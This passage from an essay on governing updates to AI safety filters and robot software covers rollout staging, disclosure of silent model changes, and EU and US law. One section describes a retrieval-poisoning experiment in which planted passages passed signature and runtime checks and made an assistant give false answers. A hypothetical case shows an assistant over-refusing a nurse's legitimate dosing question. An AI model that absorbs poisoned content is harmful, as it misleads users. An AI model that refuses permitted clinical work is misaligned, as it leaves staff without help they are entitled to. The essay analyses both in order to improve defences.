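2. The team tests the copy on clear cases that it must get right, on attacks and difficult cases, and on a sample of real traffic. Examples that prompted the change don't count towards the result.
3. An independent person reviews the change.
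4. The new rules run in *shadow mode*. They judge a sample of live requests, but their verdicts have no effect.
5. The new rules take effect for a limited share of the traffic and, if no problem appears, for all of it. If one does, the previous rules stay in force or return.

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at Cisco. Every version of the filter is *immutable*, meaning nobody changes it after release. A new version runs next to the old one, and Cisco gradually moves customers over. To roll back, it directs their requests to the old version, which is still running. Immutable versions also make the logs more reliable, because a version number always refers to exactly the same rules.

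Cisco releases different kinds of change at different speeds. A new text pattern can go out fast, once engineers have run it on all the requests in their database and inspected every verdict that changed. A new model takes days to weeks because its effects are harder to predict, and a pattern can fill the gap in the meantime. This division is sensible, but CrowdStrike's faulty file also consisted of patterns. Engineers can easily predict which requests a pattern will match, but it is much harder to predict whether the pattern will crash the program that reads it. Cisco's next step, testing the complete filter with the new patterns, is better suited to finding that kind of fault.

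Neither paper reports how many bad updates its procedure has stopped. Pal and colleagues report that their system, in production, blocked fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and let through fewer than 2% of illegitimate ones, but these error rates could result from good rules as much as from careful releases.

Shadow mode can show that the old and new rules disagree, but not which is wrong. Pal and colleagues therefore ask a stronger model for a verdict without showing it the filter's decision. People then settle the cases where the model and the filter disagree, and review a sample of those where they agree. Shadow mode also works better for a chat filter than for a robot. A log can show that a new braking rule would have stopped the robot at a crossing, but not whether a cyclist would then have run into it. A shadow rule that runs in the same program as the live rule can also crash both.

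Protection against outdated updates can block a rollback. A robot that rejects every map with a lower sequence number than its current one will reject last week's map even when the company wants to restore it. The company has to reissue the old map with a higher number and a new signature. It should practise this in advance, because the keyholders may be asleep when the fault appears.

### How slowly to release a fix

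Staging delays good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose the robots' cutting in front of bus passengers causes one harmful event a day across the fleet of 10,000, and the company has a fix. It could send the fix to every robot at once, or to 1% of them first, to 10% six hours later, and to the rest six hours after that.

If the fix is good, staging leaves 99% of the fleet unrevised for a quarter of a day and 90% for another quarter. By the exposure formula used earlier for slow updates, the delay costs

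0.25 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.47 events.

Now suppose that the fix is bad and adds one harmful event per 100 robot-days, and that the company notices after six hours. On all 10,000 robots, it causes 25 events in that time. On the 100 robots of the first stage, it causes 0.25. Staging therefore avoids 24.75 events when the update is bad and costs 0.47 when it is good. If p is the share of updates that are bad, staging pays when

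p × 24.75 > (1 − p) × 0.47,

which is true if more than about 2% of updates are bad.

The weakest assumption is that the company will notice the problem with only 100 robots. In six hours, they complete 25 robot-days, and the chance that the fault causes at least one harmful event in that time is 22%. To notice it that early, the company needs signs more common than injuries, such as sudden stops, near misses or a change in the share of blocked movements. Staging still works fairly well without these signs. If the company stops the rollout only at the end of a stage in which a harmful event has happened, a bad update causes 3.8 harmful events on average, because the second stage usually reveals the fault.

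A full release would reveal the fault much faster, though, because an event would occur about every 14 minutes. If the company stopped the release after one hour instead of six, only about four events would occur, so staging could prevent far fewer. The table shows how far such changes move the threshold.

| Case | Events caused by delaying a good fix | Events avoided if the fix is bad | Staging pays if the share of bad updates exceeds |
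|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.47 | 24.75 | 1.9% |
| Only harmful events reveal the fault during staging | 0.47 | 21.2 | 2.2% |
| The company stops a full release after one hour | 0.47 | 3.9 | 11% |
| The old fault causes ten events a day | 4.7 | 24.75 | 16% |
| Robots avoid bus stops during the rollout, which prevents 90% of the old harm | 0.05 | 24.75 | 0.2% |

A company can only guess what share of its updates are bad, particularly if it has released few. The share is probably higher for retrained controllers than for new slow zones on the map. But the last row shows that the company can be both fast and cautious if it restricts the robots at once and then releases the repair in stages. Restricting the whole fleet at once is also risky, as Cloudflare's kill switch shows, so the company should use a restriction it has tried before.

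The calculation also assumes that the first robots are typical of the fleet. If all 100 work in a flat city in summer, their trips won't show that the new controller brakes too late on icy hills. And a rollout that begins at noon ends at midnight, so a mistake in the school rule would reach every robot before any of them had driven past the school at half past eight the next morning.

### Genuine updates with harmful content

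As Feretzakis and Papaspyridis expected, the poisoned pack in the Raspberry Pi study passed both sets of checks because it was new, compatible and signed with the publisher's current key. To make it, they chose 30 questions that the assistant had answered correctly, wrote five short passages for each that repeated the question and gave a wrong answer, and added these 150 passages to the original 950.

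Afterwards the assistant answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different answer to one. The device also had checks that run while it answers, but together they stopped only one of the 14 planted answers. One check withholds an answer if the retrieved passages aren't similar enough to the question. The planted passages repeated the question, so they scored higher than genuine passages usually do. Another tests whether the passages support the answer, and the researchers had written the planted passages to do so. The checks had no way to detect that the passages were false.

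The experiment has limits. The researchers chose the questions in advance, tested the attack on one model and used a fixed template that an attentive editor might have noticed. They also didn't look for the smallest number of passages that would work. But these limits don't change the conclusion that someone has to examine the content before it is signed.

A sabotaged set of safety rules would probably be harder to detect than a mistaken one. A mistake tends to show up wherever the rule applies, while a saboteur can choose a case that hardly ever occurs. He might leave a gap in the restricted area outside one school, and a staged rollout would show nothing unusual. Testing against known answers helps if the harm is widespread. If the publisher tests each new pack on a random 5% of the questions people ask, the chance that the test includes at least one spoiled answer is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰) when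 the saboteur has spoiled 30 answers, but only 5% when he has spoiled one.

Outsiders can also get harmful content into an update. If a company refines its rules from live traffic, users can influence those rules, and somebody could send thousands of similar requests to make a forbidden use look normal. Pal and colleagues remove near-duplicates, record where each example came from and limit how many examples one source can contribute. At Uber, the program that drafts changes can't approve them or alter the labels on the test cases.

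Requiring several signatures, as TUF allows, offers some protection against a dishonest employee, but only if the signers check what they sign. They can realistically do this for a map or a page of written rules. Two people can compare the new school area with the council's letter in a few minutes, but no number of signers could find a hidden instruction by reading a model's weights.

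## Who may change the rules, and what the law requires

Whoever holds the signing keys can change the delivery robots' street map, but may have no right to do so. The ability to make a change depends on who has the keys, the passwords or the server, while the authority to make it comes from a law, a contract or somebody's consent. The two often belong to different people. A vehicle regulator has the authority to demand a recall, but no key to send the remedy. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove its safeguards even if the licence forbids it. Under OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, the company runs the safety software, but the published terms do not make clear whether it may block a lawful request.

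### A hospital assistant that changed overnight

Suppose a hospital has spent three months validating an assistant that answers nurses' questions about medicines. The model and its safety rules run on a provider's servers. One evening the provider learns that people in distress have been asking the model how much paracetamol would kill them, and it tightens the rules for all its customers. That night a nurse who is treating an overdose asks at what dose paracetamol damages the liver. The assistant answered this correctly in all the hospital's tests, but now it refuses and recommends a helpline.

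The provider clearly could make this change. Its claim to the authority rests on having trained the model and being able to see misuse across all its customers, which no single hospital can. The hospital, as operator, knows who is asking and why, has tested the assistant on its own cases, and is responsible for the patient. Ownership gives the hospital only a weak claim here, because it owns just the screens. Ownership gives a much stronger claim to a patient with a pacemaker or a family with a household robot, who have to live with the result. The regulator represents people who signed no contract, such as the patient with the overdose, and can bind all the other parties.

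The case for changing the rules immediately is that, if the danger is real, people will die during the notice period. With two weeks' notice, the model would keep giving people in distress the information they ask for until the change took effect, and the announcement might attract more of them. The case for notice and consent is that an immediate change leaves the hospital using a system it hasn't validated. The stricter rule also may not be safer there, because the provider designed it with people at home in mind and couldn't test it on every ward that uses the model.

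The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because the provider can change the rule at different times for different customers. Suppose the old rule contributes to one serious harm a day across all customers, and the hospital accounts for 0.1% of the traffic. If everyone keeps the old rule for ten days while customers retest, it contributes to ten more serious harms. If only the hospital keeps it, the expected number is 0.01, and probably less, because its users are nurses at work. The provider could therefore change the rule at once for the public and later for customers who have validated the system and know their users.

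This reasoning fails if the fault endangers the hospital's own patients, for example because the model recommends the wrong doses. Delay then does the most harm at the hospital, so the provider should act immediately and tell the hospital at the same time, so that the night staff know to use the printed dosing tables. But the provider should ask the hospital before loosening a rule, because there is rarely any hurry and the hospital may have relied on the old restriction.

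### What providers disclose about their changes

A hospital can only object to a change it knows about. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much outsiders can learn about changes to models in use. It defines an update as silent if it materially affects what users experience and the provider doesn't publicly disclose it. The definition covers new filters, even if the model's weights stay the same.

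The researchers scored nine companies that offer their own models to developers on 29 questions. The questions cover version names, change logs, the retirement of old models, the link between safety tests and the versions in use, reproducibility, whether the chatbot and the developer service run the same model, and whether outsiders can monitor the service. They used only public documents and ordinary developer access.

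| Provider | Points | Share of the applicable maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% |
| xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek | 15 each | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% |

The maximum is 37 points, or 35 for Cohere and AI21, which have no comparable chatbot. The researchers also used public records to check seven hosting services, which run models for other companies, against four separate criteria. AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate each met three, and Fireworks AI met two.

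A few of the individual answers matter more to the hospital than the totals. Seven of the nine providers publish numerical results of safety tests, but none lets outsiders confirm that the system they are using is the one it tested. Anthropic comes closest, because it names the exact version it tested. Only two providers point out safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

Five providers document how a customer can stay on one version of a model. However, no public mechanism lets the hospital confirm that the system prompt and the classifiers around the model have stayed the same, and no provider ties its content policy to a model version. The hospital could therefore have stayed on one version and still run into the new refusal. Customers who use a general model name get even less stability. DeepSeek's change log shows ten releases behind the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months.

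Providers can do better. Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents, so a customer can later check that the file is identical to the one it tested. That hash wouldn't cover a filter that runs separately, but a provider could publish a hash for the filter too.

One rater assigned the scores, although a co-author audited the evidence behind them. A zero means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public proof of a practice. It isn't evidence of misconduct, because the provider may well keep excellent internal records.

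They propose replacing vague legal terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

- If a change shifts a model's abilities beyond a set threshold, significantly alters what it refuses in a fixed safety test, or adds a dangerous ability, the provider has to evaluate the system again in full.
- If the answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift beyond a threshold, the provider has to update its documentation.
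- If the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a classifier or the tools the model may use, it has to log and disclose this within a fixed time.

The paracetamol rule would set off the third trigger and perhaps the first. But if the provider has a week to disclose the change, the nurse learns of it six days too late. The proposal mainly serves regulators and outside researchers. A customer who depends on the system at night needs an automatic message when the change takes effect. Providers could object that such messages help people get around the filter, but a message can give the subject and time of the change without revealing what the filter looks for.

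Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their thresholds are illustrative and that providers might tune their models to the fixed tests. They also want legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest, because six of the nine providers have terms that restrict it or could be read as restricting it. Cohere, which has the highest percentage in the table, bans benchmarking outright.

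### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

US medical device law gives manufacturers a way to obtain authority for a change before they need it. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and submits the plan together with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan for an AI-enabled device should have three parts:

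1. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes.
2. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, including how it handles data and retraining.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs their benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new submission. The current version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has the same three elements. The guidance isn't binding, but the underlying statute is. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission.

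In a letter of 9 July 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared such a plan for two Medtronic programs that run inside insulin pumps. One, SmartGuard, adjusts the dose every five minutes. The other stops the insulin when a patient's blood sugar is low or about to be. Medtronic's comparison of SmartGuard with the version already on the market lists every characteristic as the same, so the plan was probably the main change.

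Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retune the program that predicts low blood sugar, provided that the new version misses no more dangerous lows than the old one in a specified test. The FDA has approved the change in advance, so the manufacturer can release the new version as soon as it passes. But the manufacturer would need a new submission to offer SmartGuard to children under seven, for whom it isn't currently intended, because that is a major change in intended use. It would also need one for any departure from the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA warns that a device changed without a required submission would be legally adulterated and misbranded.

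Under a plan of this kind, the manufacturer does the requalification work before a fault appears, so urgent fixes are delayed less. The plan helps only with changes the manufacturer foresaw, and nobody foresaw the paracetamol rule. It also requires the manufacturer to control what it promises to test. A company that builds a medical device on another company's cloud model can't keep to its protocol if the provider can change the filters without notice. The device maker needs a frozen copy of the model or a contract that forbids unannounced changes.

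Under the EU's AI Act, a change to an AI system after sale is a *substantial modification* if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system then needs a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

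The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law, such as lifts.

The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold for general-purpose models based on computing power. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly suits further training. Editing a system prompt requires no training, but it can affect what a model refuses more than a week of fine-tuning does.

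### Security updates and cars

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from 11 December 2027, requires manufacturers of connected products to deal with security flaws during a *support period*. This lasts at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must supply security updates separately from updates that change what the product does. Separate updates let an owner who dislikes a robot's new speed limit refuse it without also refusing a security fix and leaving the robot open to attack.

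The Act is less useful for ordinary safety faults. When the delivery robots cut in front of bus passengers, no attacker is involved, so the duty to fix security flaws doesn't apply. Cars and medical devices are largely outside the Act because they have their own rules.

UN Regulation 156 governs changes to vehicle software in the EU, Japan and many other countries. A carmaker must have an audited system for managing updates and check before each update whether it affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the authorities must assess the change first. The carmaker must also tell the user what an over-the-air update is for before the car installs it. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles, so Waymo needed no prior federal approval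 to install the software for its recalls.

China gives its authorities more say. Since 2021 its industry ministry has barred carmakers from adding or updating automated-driving functions over the air without approval. In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator issued a notice that also covers driver assistance. Carmakers must test an update and file it with the authorities before they release it, and they may not use updates to hide defects that require a recall.

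Like a staged rollout, requiring updates to be filed in advance delays good updates as well as bad ones. Filing rules should therefore be more lenient for emergency restrictions than for new features, so that a carmaker can restrict a faulty function at once and file the repair afterwards.

### Who pays for a bad update or a missing one

The laws described so far concern whether and how a company may change a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, determines who pays when a defective product hurts somebody. It covers products that come onto the market or into service from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026" so that products first sold on the 9th don't fall between the two directives.

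People may be able to use the new rules sooner in some countries than in others, because a directive normally binds companies only through national law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had adopted its law by June 2026. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland hadn't published a draft. The United Kingdom is considering a similar reform. Its Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

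Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use purely for work, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. The hospital therefore couldn't recover the cost of revalidating its assistant, but a patient who was harmed might have a claim.

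The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states that software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A company therefore can't avoid liability by moving its safety rules between the two.

#### Why control matters

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This made sense for a ladder, which leaves the manufacturer's hands in the shop. The new directive removes the defence if the defect comes from any of these, provided that it is within the manufacturer's control:

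- a *related service*, meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions
- software, including updates
- a lack of updates that the product needs to stay safe
- a substantial modification

The definition of control is therefore important. Under the European Commission's 2022 proposal, quoted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, a manufacturer had control over what it authorised other companies to supply or modify. Under the final text, a manufacturer also has control if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". So a company able to correct a product can be liable for not doing so, even if it never promised updates.

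For a household robot, the rules work out roughly as follows:

| What happens | Can the manufacturer argue that the defect arose after sale? |
|---|---|
| An update makes the robot grip too hard | No, because the manufacturer supplied the update |
| An attacker uses a flaw that the manufacturer could have patched but didn't | No, because a necessary update was missing |
| The manufacturer offers a patch and the owner doesn't install it | Probably yes, because installing it was up to the owner |
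| The owner installs somebody else's software without the manufacturer's consent | Probably yes |

The defence in the third row protects manufacturers less than it seems to. It isn't available if the fault already existed on the day of sale. In that case, a visitor injured by the robot can still claim full compensation from the manufacturer, because a third party's failure to act, here the owner's, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If the injured person is the owner and negligently ignored the patch, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

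The European Union's directive also creates no duty to supply updates, according to its preamble. A manufacturer may stop sending them, but it risks having to pay for the harm that follows. Internet access isn't a related service, so the manufacturer isn't liable for a failed connection. But a product that relies on the internet and becomes unsafe without it could be defective, so a robot that needs authorization from a server to brake would be hard to defend.

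In the hospital example, suppose the refusal delayed treatment and the patient's liver failed. The provider couldn't argue that the defect arose after sale, because the provider itself had changed the rule. The patient would still have to show that the assistant was less safe than people may expect, and the provider would reply that a nurse can look up a dose elsewhere. The provider might also argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. The preamble's examples of information are media files and e-books, so it is unclear whether a court would accept that argument.

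A contract in which the hospital accepts overnight changes wouldn't affect the patient's claim, because the directive doesn't let companies limit their liability to injured people by contract. The contract can settle who has the authority to change the rules, but only between the parties who signed it. Matheson advises companies to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance, and who decides when it needs correcting. This advice also suits the hospital, which would itself count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the assistant without the provider's consent and then supplied it to other clinics.

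### Whether the directive penalises central control

At first sight, the directive penalises manufacturers that keep control, since they lose a defence that others keep. Whether it does so overall depends on when defects arise. Let a be the number of harmful events a year from defects that were present at sale, and b the number from defects that arise later. A manufacturer that can't update its products is liable for a. One that can is liable for both kinds, but its updates prevent some of them. If r is the share of harm that remains and bad updates cause c further events, it is liable for

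r(a + b) + c.

Keeping control therefore lowers its liability if r is less than (a − c)/(a + b). The table uses c = 1 and assumes that every event costs the same.

| Events a year from defects present at sale | Events a year from later defects | Control lowers the manufacturer's liability if updates prevent more than | Control lowers total harm if updates prevent more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 5% |
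| 10 | 10 | 55% | 5% |
| 2 | 10 | 92% | 8% |

In the first row, the directive gives the manufacturer an incentive to keep control, because without it the manufacturer has to pay for its original mistakes year after year and can't correct them. The last row is worrying because updates that prevent half of the harm would cut the total from 12 events a year to seven but raise the number the manufacturer pays for from two to seven, so a manufacturer that cared only about liability would sell a product that nobody can update.

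Real products are probably closer to the first two rows. A security flaw that attackers discover in the third year was usually in the code from the start, so it belongs to a. The manufacturer can try to show that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the knowledge of the time. But the preamble applies that test to the whole period of control, so the defence gets weaker the longer the manufacturer can update the product.

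Other laws limit how far a manufacturer can avoid control. Once the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, most connected products will need security updates throughout their support period. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. So the manufacturer of the delivery robots couldn't safely choose the strategy in the last row, at least in the first five years.

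Among manufacturers that do keep control, the directive favours those that can correct faults quickly, because a lower r means fewer claims. This favours central servers, since with the earlier figures for the robots, a server change leaves 0.04 harmful events after release, compared with ten for a device update. The manufacturer also pays for c, so the directive gives it a reason to avoid bad updates by testing and staging its releases.

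The law works less well for older products, because an injured person generally has ten years from sale to bring a claim, while the support period may end after five. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but ordinary updates don't. A manufacturer that keeps its signing keys after the fifth year can still send updates, so it may be liable for failing to send one that was needed. If it destroys the keys, it can argue that it no longer has control, but this leaves the owners worse off. Handing the keys to another company doesn't clearly end its control, because the definition of control includes being able to supply updates through a third party. No court has yet decided whether a manufacturer can end its liability for later defects by making its own products impossible to repair.
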